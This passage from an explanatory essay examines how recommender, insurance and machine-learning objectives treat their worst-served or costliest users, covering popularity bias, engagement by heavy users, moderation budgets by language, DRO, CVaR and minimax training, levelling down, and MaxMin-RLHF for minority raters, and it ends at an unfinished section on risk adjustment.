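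*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that popularity bias persists in recommenders built on language models, but it broke down the errors by item, not by user. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three language models repeatedly choose ten posts from a hundred. Even when the models saw only the text, the chosen posts came from accounts with about 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for rejected posts. When the models also saw likes and retweets, the average for chosen posts rose to about 116,000. A few huge accounts can dominate such averages, and the experiment included no readers with tastes of their own. It suggests that people who prefer obscure writers might be badly served, but it does not measure this.

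Nearly all of this evidence comes from offline tests, which hide some of a person's past choices and check whether the software can predict them. These tests count a recommendation as a mistake if the person never watched the film, even if they would have loved it. They may also reward the software for recommending a film the person would have found anyway. People who are badly served may leave and stop supplying data, a process that *Stay or Stray* (2026) models.

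*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) points out a further problem with comparing averages. Someone who listens half to hits and half to unknown bands might be recommended only moderately popular songs, and the averages would still match. The researchers, most of them at Amazon Music, compare the whole distribution instead. They also adjust a trained model's internal activity for each listener as it makes recommendations. In their tests this brought recommendations closer to each person's mix of popular and obscure items without lowering overall quality.

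### Heavy users

Online activity is concentrated, though less so than health spending. In Liu and colleagues' data, the more active half of users accounted for 75 to 80 percent of interactions, while the half of Americans with the highest health spending account for 97 percent of the total.

If a new ranking made everyone watch 1 percent longer, someone who watches five hours a day would add three minutes and someone who watches ten minutes would add six seconds. A service paid by the minute would gain as much from the first person as from 30 people like the second. But a heavy viewer has fewer spare hours, so the new ranking may not increase their viewing by the same percentage.

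Twitch's developers set different goals for recommendations to frequent viewers and to new or occasional ones. For new and occasional viewers, they put most of the weight on getting them to start watching. For frequent viewers, who bring in most of the revenue from purchases, they also gave weight to longer viewing, chatting, following and spending. Even before that split, a two-week test of models that predicted chatting, following and spending had raised revenue per frequent viewer by 0.56 percent, with no significant change for other viewers. Gu and colleagues treat spending as a sign of a stronger bond with a streamer. They did not report whether anyone regretted the purchases, so the test shows that Twitch tries to get more money from frequent viewers, but not that this harms them.

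Some of the evidence of harm comes from the companies' own research. In 2019 Facebook researchers published a survey of 20,000 American users, matched with records of their activity. They estimated that at most 3.1 percent of users both had trouble controlling their use and blamed Facebook for serious problems with sleep, work or relationships. Those users spent more time on the site than others, especially at night. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that, according to an internal Facebook document, about one in eight users had compulsive use that affected their lives. The gap between the two estimates suggests that they depend heavily on how problem use is defined.

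Lawsuits have made more of this research public. Documents in a Kentucky case, reported in 2024, showed that TikTok's researchers had linked compulsive use to anxiety and to weaker memory and empathy. TikTok said the reports quoted its documents misleadingly. A filing unsealed in November 2025 described a Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had ended the project because the method was flawed, and that participants who already thought Facebook was bad for them had felt better after quitting.

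Meta's objection is serious because people in such a study know whether they have quit. Surveys have a different problem. Heavy use may make people depressed, but depressed people may also spend more time online, and losing a job could cause both.

Randomized experiments deal with the second problem. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which slightly improved their self-reported well-being. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, found that temporary payments for using social media less reduced use even after the payments ended, and that people used it less when they could set limits in advance. It estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. These experiments are good evidence that many people use social media more than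 they want to, but they do not establish that harm is concentrated among the heaviest users. They also do not establish that the ranking objective causes the harm, because deactivating an account removes messages, notifications and other features along with the ranked feed.

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to their services when she was young. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes as a finding that the companies had designed their services to be addictive. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube is also appealing the $6 million award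 (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

The jury's verdict supports the claim that these services can seriously harm a heavy user, but because the jury considered only one person's case, the verdict doesn't show how common such harm is or whether it rises with use.

### Moderation in less profitable languages

Some users cost a platform more to serve because some costs of moderating posts in a language barely depend on how many people speak it. If building and checking a filter for abusive posts costs $2 million a year, the platform spends 4 cents per user for a language with 50 million users and $10 per user for one with 200,000.

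In 2021 the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed thousands of internal documents. According to The New York Times, they showed that the United States received 87 percent of the company's budget for time spent classifying misinformation. North Americans made up about 10 percent of daily users, so Facebook was spending roughly 60 times as much per user there as elsewhere. The company replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checking partners, most of whom worked in other countries.

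High costs are a poor explanation for most of that gap, because the rest of the world includes hundreds of millions of people who speak Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Revenue may explain more of it. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook earned about $54 per user in the United States and Canada and $4 in Asia and the Pacific. Pressure from American politicians and journalists probably mattered too.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each of the Union's official languages. In its first report, in late 2023, X listed 2,294 people who moderated in English, 81 in German, 52 in French and one in Polish. English-speaking moderators also handle posts from outside the Union, and software does much of the moderation, so these numbers don't measure how much abuse Polish users see. A better measure would be the share of abusive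 posts in each language that are still visible after a day, based on random samples checked by native speakers.

### Training for the worst-served users

Several teams have changed the training objective to help people who get poor recommendations. Wen and colleagues used distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for an unfavorable weighting of its data. They divided users into blockbuster, diverse and niche groups, and the algorithm increased the weight of groups with high losses at each step. A small group's losses vary a lot between batches of data, so the researchers used a running average that gave the newest batch a weight of only about 10 percent.

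*Safe Collaborative Filtering* (Togashi, Oka and colleagues, 2023) instead minimizes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss among the worst-off users, in this case the bottom 30 percent. This method does not require defining the groups in advance.

Both teams measured recall, roughly the share of a person's hidden choices that appear near the top of the recommendations. The table compares ordinary training with the robust method. "Worst-served" means the group with the lowest recall in Wen and colleagues' results, and the 30 percent of users with the lowest recall in Togashi and colleagues' results.

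| Study and data | Worst-served users | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, films | 0.193 → 0.222 | 0.356 → 0.365 |
| Wen and colleagues, books | 0.123 → 0.139 | 0.130 → 0.146 |
| Togashi and colleagues, films (small dataset) | 0.1166 → 0.1279 | 0.3450 → 0.3517 |
| Togashi and colleagues, films (large dataset) | 0.2085 → 0.2152 | 0.5263 → 0.5308 |
| Togashi and colleagues, songs | 0.0963 → 0.0983 | 0.3590 → 0.3585 |

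The worst-served users gained in every test, and the average fell in only one, by about a tenth of a percent. The average can rise because ordinary training minimizes a loss on past records rather than maximizing recall on hidden choices. In Wen and colleagues' film test, however, recall for blockbuster fans fell from 0.457 to 0.451.

The gains in the second study were 2 to 3 percent on the larger datasets and about 10 percent on the smallest. Togashi and colleagues also identified the worst-off 30 percent of users separately for each method. That group may include different people under the new method, so the averages do not show how many individuals gained.

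Results depend heavily on how developers implement the objective. When Togashi and colleagues minimized CVaR without first smoothing its abrupt cutoff between users who count and users who don't, recall fell for both the worst-off and the average user on all three datasets. But *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) found that CVaR outperformed the group-based methods, both for the groups and overall, in a model that predicts a person's next choice.

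Giving extra weight to small groups is less reliable than giving it to badly served ones. Wen and colleagues also tried weighting records by the rarity of the user's group. On the book data, recall for niche readers, already the best-served group, rose from 0.153 to 0.194, while recall for bestseller readers fell from 0.129 to 0.119.

Robust training may matter more over time. Wen and colleagues simulated ten rounds of recommendations, feedback and retraining. Under ordinary training, the relevance of niche users' recommendations fell from 0.3 to 0.09 while the average stayed about the same, so an operator tracking only the average would have missed the decline. Under robust training (DRO), the worst-served group's results held steady. The simulation probably exaggerates the decline, because its niche users liked only unpopular films, whereas real ones also enjoy some hits.

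Twitch's experience with real viewers is less encouraging for changes to training. Giving more weight to the records of new and occasional viewers did not improve performance. Its developers then changed the weights in the ranking formula for those viewers instead. In a two-week randomized test, the number of these viewers who watched on a given day rose by 0.15 percent, with no significant change among frequent viewers. This gain in activity may or may not mean that the new and occasional viewers were happier with what they saw.

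### Inequality in LinkedIn's experiments

Online companies test most changes by showing them to a random group of users and comparing its average activity with everyone else's. An average can hide opposite effects on different people. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn added a measure of inequality, the Atkinson index, to these tests. For n users with activity levels x₁ to xₙ, it is

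A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ x̄,

where x̄ is the average and ε, which cannot be exactly 1 in this version, sets how much the company dislikes inequality. If everyone is equally active, A is zero.

Suppose two people each visit the site five times a week, and a new feature changes their visits to one and nine. The average is still five, so a test that compares averages would show no effect. The Atkinson index does change. With ε set to 0.5, it is 1 minus the squared average of the square roots of the visits, divided by the average number of visits. The square roots are 1 and 3, which average 2, so the index rises from 0 to 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. A manager who chose that ε would accept 20 percent fewer total visits in exchange for the two people visiting equally often.

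After a year and thousands of experiments, the LinkedIn team reported that changes with no average effect often affected inequality. One promotion seemed harmless on average but made engagement less equal, and the company canceled it. Instant notifications of new jobs made engagement more equal by raising it most among members with weak professional networks. The team scrambled the published percentages to protect company data, so only the direction of that result is usable. Faster pages and an app for slow connections also mainly helped the least active members.

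A test limited to active members can show inequality falling even when it is rising across the whole site. This can happen when a feature helps moderately active members catch up with the most active ones, leaving the least active further behind. LinkedIn therefore also estimated the effect on all members.

The index measures activity and counts more of it as better. LinkedIn found that bundling notifications reduced inequality because it mainly affected the most active members. The change may have helped those members if they had been checking the site compulsively, or hurt them if they had been answering job offers, but the index would fall by the same amount in either case.

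### An experiment with the objective itself

A platform could test the claims about unusual and heavy users by randomly assigning people to different objectives for six months. One group would keep the existing ranking, another would get a model trained to reduce the largest losses, and a third would get a ranking that gave no credit for heavy users' extra viewing time. Researchers would first sort everyone by past use and by how uncommon their tastes were, so that they could follow the same people throughout. They would report satisfaction, sleep, mood, regretted time and whether people left for each tenth of users on both measures.

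Each group would need a separately trained model. Otherwise one group's choices would affect what the others saw, which would make the difference between the objectives look smaller than it is.

To find out whether harm is concentrated, researchers would need to compare the effects on heavy and light users. They would need about 12,500 of each under each of the two objectives being compared to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between the effects on well-being, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Twitch trained its models on the records of six million viewers, so recruiting enough people would be easier than the rest of the study. The platform would also have to repeatedly ask them how they feel over a period of months, and publish the answers even if the most profitable objective turned out to be the most harmful.

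## Whether objectives that weight the worst outcomes protect the tail

In offline tests, training on the largest losses usually helped the worst-served users of recommender systems a little. An operator could use the same kind of objective for medical care or parcels, but whether it would protect people in the expensive tail depends mainly on whose losses the operator counts.

### CVaR, DRO and minimax

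Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss among the worst-off fraction q of cases, can also be written as

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊]/q },

where L is the loss in a randomly chosen case, E is the average over all cases, and (L − t)₊ is the amount by which L exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose four people lose $10, $20, $30 and $100, and q is one half. The worse-off half lose $65 on average. With t at $30, the only excess is $70, which averages $17.50 over the four people. Dividing by one half gives $35, and adding t gives $65 again. Other values of t give the same answer or a higher one. The formula is useful because software can search for t and for the best decision at the same time, without sorting the cases first.

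Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the loss under the least favorable reweighting of the data within set limits:

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[L(θ)],

where θ is the decision and Q is any permitted reweighting. If the limits permit no reweighting, this is the ordinary average. If they let all the weight go to a single case, it is a minimax objective, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off case. A minimax objective can also be applied to groups, by minimizing the average loss of the worst-off group.

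CVaR lies in between. It is the form of DRO in which no case may count for more than 1/q times its usual weight. With q at 5 percent, the least favorable reweighting gives the worst-off 5 percent 20 times their usual weight and everyone else none, since moving weight to a smaller loss would lower the average. CVaR is therefore the average loss of the worst-off subgroup of size q (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*). If an operator keeps the 5 percent CVaR below 100, no group making up at least 5 percent of cases can have an average loss above 100, even if the operator doesn't know which groups exist. The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups, and a group making up 1 percent of cases could have an average loss of up to 500.

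### Three settings for one device

The table applies these objectives to the earlier example of a device with one fixed setting, where 95 percent of users want 0 and 5 percent want 10.

| Objective | Setting | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 4.75 |
| 20 percent CVaR | 2.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 8.75 |
| 5 percent CVaR or minimax | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

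With q at 20 percent, the worst-off fifth is one quarter minority, including every minority case, and three quarters majority. The best setting is therefore 2.5, a quarter of the way from 0 to 10. With q at 10 percent, the minority makes up half of the worst-off tenth, and the best setting is 5. Lowering q again doesn't move it further, because beyond 5 the majority would be worse off than the minority.

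As protection increases, each further unit the minority gains adds more to the majority's loss. Moving the setting from 0.5 to 2.5 adds 3.4 units to the majority's total loss for each unit the minority gains, and moving it from 2.5 to 5 adds 11.4.

Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar result for a harder version of the problem, in which each person's ideal also varies at random around the group's. As q shrinks toward zero, the setting that minimizes CVaR approaches the minimax setting, even though the method doesn't use data on who belongs to which group.

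### How much total benefit fairness can cost

In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis worked out the largest share of total benefit that a fair allocation can sacrifice. For example, a clinic might have two hours of therapy to divide between two patients. One needs an hour to recover fully, the other needs two, and both recover in proportion to the time they get. To maximize total recovery, the clinic gives each patient an hour, so the first recovers fully and the second recovers halfway, for a total of 1.5. To do the best for the worse-off patient, it gives the first 40 minutes and the second 80. Each then makes two thirds of a recovery, and the total falls by 11 percent to 1.33.

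That is the largest loss that maximizing the smallest benefit can cause with two parties. With n parties, the largest loss is 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². Under a milder rule, proportional fairness, an allocation qualifies if no alternative would produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. The largest loss under this rule is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

| Parties | Largest cost of helping the worst-off most | Largest cost of proportional fairness |
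|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

The limits assume that every party could get the same benefit if the others got nothing, and that the operator can choose any compromise between two allocations. They describe the worst possible case, so the actual loss may be far lower, but with 100 parties they rule out very little.

The factor by which the average loss can grow has no such limit. In the device example, minimax multiplies the average loss by 1/(4p(1 − p)), where p is the minority's share of users. That factor is 5.3 when the minority is 5 percent of users and about 250 when it is 0.1 percent.

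### The operator's loss and the person's loss

None of these objectives protects an expensive patient if L is the insurer's payout. Suppose five of a plan's 100 members need a treatment that costs $10,000 per patient. Without it, each would lose health they value at $8,000. Paying for all five would add $500 to every member's premium.

| Quantity to minimize | If the plan pays | If the plan refuses | Better choice |
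|---|---|---|---|
| Members' average loss | $500 | $400 | Refuse |
| 5 percent CVaR of members' losses | $500 | $8,000 | Pay |
| Plan's average payout | $500 | $0 | Refuse |
| 5 percent CVaR of the plan's payouts | $10,000 | $0 | Refuse |

Applying CVaR to members' losses reverses the decision, but applying it to the plan's payments makes refusal look 20 times as valuable as using the average does.

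Minimizing the CVaR of payouts can also shift pressure from small claims to large ones. Suppose a plan has 95 claims of $100 and five of $10,000, and a manager has time either to trim $1,500 in total from the small claims or to trim $1,000 from one large claim. Trimming the small claims lowers the average by $15 and trimming the large one lowers it by $10, so a manager who minimizes the average would trim the small claims. But trimming the small claims doesn't change the 5 percent CVaR, while trimming the large one lowers it by $200. A manager who minimizes CVaR would therefore cut the payout for one of the sickest patients, even though this saves less money.

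Insurers have good reason to worry about very large payouts, which can bankrupt a small plan, but they can buy reinsurance instead of refusing care.

Weighting the worst outcomes is therefore mainly a remedy for neglect, where the losses already fall on the people the system serves. To use it against pressure, an insurer would first have to replace its own costs in the objective with its patients' losses, and then measure those losses well. If it used complaints as a proxy for harm, for example, CVaR would protect the people who complain most.

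### When badly served users leave

The best-known early experiment on neglect, in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), modeled a loop that can make neglect worse. A service retrains its software on data from its current users. In each round, some new users join, and existing users are more likely to leave if the software serves them badly.

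Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and the share of each group that leaves equals the software's error rate for that group. Each group's size then settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate. If the error rates are 10 percent and 20 percent, the groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. The second group then supplies a third of the data, so the retrained software will probably make more errors on that group, causing more of its members to leave.

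Hashimoto and colleagues showed that this can happen even if the groups start out equal in size and accuracy. In their simulation, chance made one group slightly smaller, average-loss training then favored the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared. With DRO, both groups stayed, and accuracy held at about 80 percent.

They also tested the idea on people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and standard American English, using five mixtures of the two and both training methods. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated the software from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to estimate how the user base would change over time. DRO raised the median satisfaction of people typing African-American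 English from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share who would keep using the software from 70 to 85 percent. The figures for standard English fell slightly.

This supports using DRO against neglect, but the researchers simulated the later rounds, so nobody left or returned. The workers were also copying tweets in a dialect that might not have been their own. Their comments suggest that they particularly liked having slang completed, which the training loss did not specifically reward.

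### Hidden subgroups and bad luck

Duchi and Namkoong tested DRO by training software to recognize digits from 60,000 images, most of them handwritten and some typed, without marking which were typed. When 100 of the images were typed, DRO reduced the error rate on typed digits from 11.1 to 9.5 percent, and on typed nines from 19.0 to 10.8 percent. When a tenth were typed, the error rate on typed digits fell from 2.1 to 0.6 percent. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. Reweighting can do little for groups that are missing from the training data. With no typed images in the data, the results were mixed, and the error rate on typed sixes rose from 35.6 to 38.4 percent.

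Predicting what people will do is harder, because a large loss may be due to chance. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 former prisoners a 10 percent chance of committing another crime. About ten will, and on a standard measure each of them has a loss of 2.3, compared with 0.1 for each of the others. CVaR treats these ten as badly served, although their predicted risk was correct.

In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) trained models to predict reoffending. They then split the people in seven ways, for example into men and women, and recorded the highest group error rate in each split. Under average-loss training, this rate was about 38 percent for six of the splits and 45 percent for the split between young people and others. Minimizing the average loss of the worst-off 40 percent raised the rate in every split, by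 1 to 7 percentage points. A stricter form of DRO raised it by 4 to 11 points.

The proposed solution looks for groups with high expected losses rather than individuals with high observed losses. It assumes that similar people have similar expected losses, so one person's bad luck averages out against the results of others like them. The better version of the method lowered the worse group's error rate by 1 to 3 points in six of seven splits and left it roughly unchanged in the other. In a separate task, which involved judging how similar two words are, ordinary training performed close to chance on the hardest 5 percent of word pairs. Ordinary DRO nearly halved the error on those pairs, and the new method reduced it further.

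*Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* (Hu and Chen, 2022) applied DRO to models that predict how long patients will live. DRO often scored better on measures of fairness than methods that used patients' demographic details, though with some loss of accuracy.

### Known groups and memorized data

If an operator knows which group each person belongs to, it can minimize the worst group's average loss directly, which avoids mistaking unlucky individuals for a group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) calls this group DRO. The paper's algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training.

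One of their tests used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. A network can classify most of these images correctly from the background alone. A network trained to minimize average loss classified 97 percent of test images correctly, but only 60 percent in the group where it was least accurate.

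At first, group DRO helped little or not at all on two of the three datasets. Large networks can memorize their training data, and these classified almost every training image correctly under either objective. The worst group's training loss was already close to zero, so group DRO could barely reduce it further. Group DRO began to work when the researchers prevented memorization by stopping training early or penalizing large weights. The network could then no longer fit every training image, so the objective affected which ones it classified correctly. In the bird test, with the penalty, accuracy on the worst group was 21 percent under average-loss training and 85 percent under group DRO.

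The smallest group's accuracy was still 15 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1 point for the largest. When the researchers changed the algorithm to push training loss lower for smaller groups, accuracy on the worst group rose from 85 to 91 percent.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and these labels are expensive to collect. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues avoided most of that cost in *Just Train Twice* (2021). They trained a network briefly, listed the training examples it misclassified, and trained a second network with those examples repeated many times. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in four standard tests.

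| Method | Birds | Hair color | Sentence pairs | Abusive comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

CVaR did much worse than Just Train Twice, although both concentrate on examples with large losses. CVaR picks new examples at every step, and in the bird test its selection sometimes contained only a fifth of the waterbirds on land, while the fixed list in Just Train Twice contained 87.5 percent. When Liu and colleagues updated the list every ten rounds of training, accuracy on the worst group fell to 77 percent.

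Just Train Twice still needs some group labels, which an operator will not have for a group it has never thought of. The method uses a smaller dataset with group labels to choose settings such as how long to train each network. Choosing these settings by average accuracy instead lowered accuracy on the worst group from 87 to 62.5 percent for birds and from 81 to 41 percent for hair color.

### Whether simple rebalancing does as well

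Later work suggests that much of the benefit of these methods came from balancing the data. The simplest way to do that is to throw away examples from large groups until all groups are the same size.

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with showing the network examples from every group equally often. Rebalancing came close to group DRO for birds (88 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 91) and hair color (83 and 89), but for sentence pairs it did worse than average-loss training. Rebalancing has done better in later comparisons. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, a 2025 paper on a more elaborate method, acknowledges that simple balancing is competitive with complex methods. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which discarding data from the majority worked for large networks but giving the minority extra weight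 did not. Memorization would explain the difference, because a network has zero loss on examples it has fully memorized, and extra weight doesn't change that.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) studies an alternative to group DRO that takes less compute. A network trained in the ordinary way often learns to recognize both the bird and the background, but its last layer relies too much on the background. Retraining only that layer, on new examples, can correct this. In the experiments, retraining helped when the new examples were better balanced between groups than the original ones, but not when they were equally unbalanced. The results did not support the initial hypothesis that the benefit came from a subtle effect of how networks learn.

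*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) left out tests in which only the group sizes change because, by September 2026, the standard methods performed about equally well on them. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reviews earlier studies reporting that equal group sizes are not always best. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) instead chose a weight for each example. This method beat group DRO while using fewer group labels, and beat last-layer retraining on balanced data by an average of 1 percentage point.

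An operator that knows its groups can therefore get most of the benefit without a minimax objective, but one that doesn't may still need something like DRO. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts a large model that predicts from tables of data by comparing each new record with labeled examples. In a simulation where two large groups supplied 90 percent of the examples, the model averaged about 66 percent accuracy across four groups but only 31 percent on the worst. For records from small groups, the model gave most of its attention to examples from other groups. The researchers sorted the examples into likely groups by similarity and applied group DRO to those groups, adjusting only 0.016 percent of the model's weights. The median share of attention that the model gave to examples from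 a small-group record's own group rose from 23 to 56 percent. Across five real datasets, the method was substantially more accurate on the worst group than the other robust methods tested that used no group labels.

All these methods assume that the minority in the training data resembles the minority the system will later serve. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested what happens when it does not. For example, a network might be trained on blond men without glasses and then tested on blond men with glasses. For last-layer retraining on balanced data, worst-group accuracy fell from 81 to 50 percent on the celebrity photographs but by only 1 point on the bird photographs.

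### Outliers, small samples and classifiers

An objective that gives more weight to the largest losses also gives more weight to data errors that look like large losses. Suppose a clerk's errors make it appear that 1 percent of the device's users want a setting of 100, while 94 percent want 0 and 5 percent want 10. Average loss is then lowest at 1.5. The 5 percent CVaR is lowest at 20, where the majority lose 400 each and the real minority 100 each. The maximum loss is lowest at 50. Both real groups would lose less at 5, the setting that CVaR and minimax gave before the errors, than at 20 or 50.

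Statisticians usually give outliers less weight, while DRO gives them more. Hashimoto and colleagues regard it as an open question whether one method can both protect unknown minorities and resist bad data. An operator can check the records with the largest losses by hand, but may mistake the records of people with unusual needs for errors.

CVaR also uses less of the data. With 1,000 records, an average draws on all of them, while the 5 percent CVaR depends mostly on 50. If losses vary as much among those 50 as among the rest, the CVaR estimate is about 4.5 times as uncertain as the average. Duchi and Namkoong prove that some stricter forms of DRO can need even more data. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many records, but halving the error under one of the forms they tested takes eight times as many in the worst case.

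For some classifiers, DRO makes no difference. In 2018 Weihua Hu and colleagues pointed out that if every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, the least favorable reweighting only moves weight onto the mistakes. Suppose one classifier gets 10 percent of cases wrong, spread evenly over everyone. Another gets 9 percent wrong, and those cases are every member of one small group. The 20 percent CVaR is 0.5 for the first classifier and 0.45 for the second, so minimizing CVaR selects the classifier that fails the whole group, as minimizing the average does. Group labels solve this by making it possible to minimize the worst group's error rate, which is 10 percent under the first classifier and 100 percent under the second.

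### Levelling down

Levelling down means narrowing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Suppose software misreads 5 percent of one group's medical scans and 20 percent of another's, and the second group's scans are so blurred that no software could do better. To equalize the error rates, the software would have to misread 20 percent of the first group's scans too. If that group had 1,000 patients, 150 more would get a wrong result, and nobody would benefit.

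Methods that aim at equality often have this result. Dominik Zietlow and colleagues reported in 2022 that existing fairness methods for image classifiers tended to narrow gaps by reducing accuracy for every group, with the largest drops in the groups that had been most accurately classified.

A minimax objective permits levelling down but does not require it. Both versions of the scan software have a worst-group error rate of 20 percent, so they are equally good under minimax. A simple repair is to break ties by minimizing the second-worst group's loss, then the third-worst, and so on. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Natalia Martinez, Martin Bertran and Guillermo Sapiro, 2020) considers only models in which one group's loss cannot be reduced without raising another's, which rules out the version that misreads 20 percent of every group's scans.

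These repairs prevent needless harm but still allow a large sacrifice for a small gain. In the device example, minimax makes the majority's loss 100 times as large. This isn't levelling down, because the minority benefits. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their method to John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off group, and accept that it is open to the same criticisms, including extreme aversion to risk. An operator could instead limit the worst group's loss and minimize the average within that limit. With a limit of 49, the manufacturer would choose a setting of 3. Each member of the majority would then lose 9 and each member of the minority 49. The average loss would be 11, less than half the average under minimax.

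### Language models and minority raters

Developers of language models face the device manufacturer's problem when people disagree about what makes a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which one a rater will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If nine in ten raters prefer long answers and the rest prefer short ones, a single reward model will score long answers higher, and the language model may learn to give everyone long ones.

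Ordinary preference training doesn't even minimize the raters' total loss, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 90 raters enjoy a joke, gaining 1 point each, and it offends 10 others, who lose 20 points each. The joke does 110 points more harm than good but wins 90 percent of comparisons. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that this training in effect ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

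*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, applied the minimax idea to this problem. The method divides the raters into groups, then alternates between fitting a reward model to each group's choices and moving each rater to the group whose model best predicts that rater's choices. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' average rewards. Suppose 90 percent of people are in the majority group. A long answer satisfies all of the majority and none of the minority, a short answer does the reverse, and a medium one satisfies 70 percent of each. Averaging favors the long answer because it satisfies the most people, while the max-min rule favors the medium one because it satisfies at least 70 percent of every group.

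Chakraborty and colleagues reported that their method raised the minority groups' win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answers were preferred, by more than 33 percent without worsening the majority's results. But they had built the groups around clearly conflicting preferences, such as one for positive answers and another for brief ones, and real raters probably don't divide so neatly. Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues (2024) used more realistic data from surveys in several countries. They trained a language model directly on each country's preferences with a version of group DRO, and the model became better at predicting the answers of the country it had served worst.

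Applying the max-min rule also requires identifying the worst-off group, which can't be done from comparisons between answers alone. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model would not change its predictions about which answer the group prefers, but it would make the group seem better off, and training might then stop favoring the answers that group prefers. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale, for example by measuring each group's reward relative to its reward for the answers the model gave before this training.

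Some of the conflict disappears if the language model can detect what each user wants. A model that gives short answers to people who ask for them does not have to give everyone medium-length answers, just as the manufacturer could satisfy both groups with a device that recognized its user.

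## Whether constraints and corrected payments protect the tail

A regulator can also leave an operator's objective alone and change what the operator may refuse or what it earns from costly cases. An insurer still wants to save money under these rules, so its most expensive members are protected only if the rules and payments cover every profitable way of shortchanging them.

### Limits on harm and prices on harm

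Suppose an operator chooses x, which costs it C(x) and does other people harm H(x), and a regulator caps the harm. If the cap binds and x can vary smoothly, the operator's best choice satisfies

C′(x) + λH′(x) = 0,

which is also the condition for minimizing C(x) + λH(x). Here λ is the amount the operator would save if the regulator allowed one more unit of harm. A binding cap therefore has the same effect as charging the operator λ for each unit of harm. If the cap is too loose to bind, λ is zero and the rule changes nothing.

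A cap on refusals and a charge per refusal have different effects when circumstances change. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for a service. The first refusal would save it about $10,000, and each further refusal would save $10 less. A cap of 300 refusals and a charge of $7,000 per refusal would both stop the insurer at 300, where another refusal would save about $7,000. But if the price of the service doubles, the savings double too, so an insurer facing the charge will refuse 650 requests, while a capped insurer will still refuse 300. If the price halves instead, the insurer facing the charge will stop refusing requests altogether, including those for useless treatment.

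Neither policy protects the most expensive patients, because under both the insurer refuses the requests that save it the most. To protect those patients, the regulator would have to set a separate cap for expensive services or make the charge rise with the harm.

### How risk adjustment sets a payment

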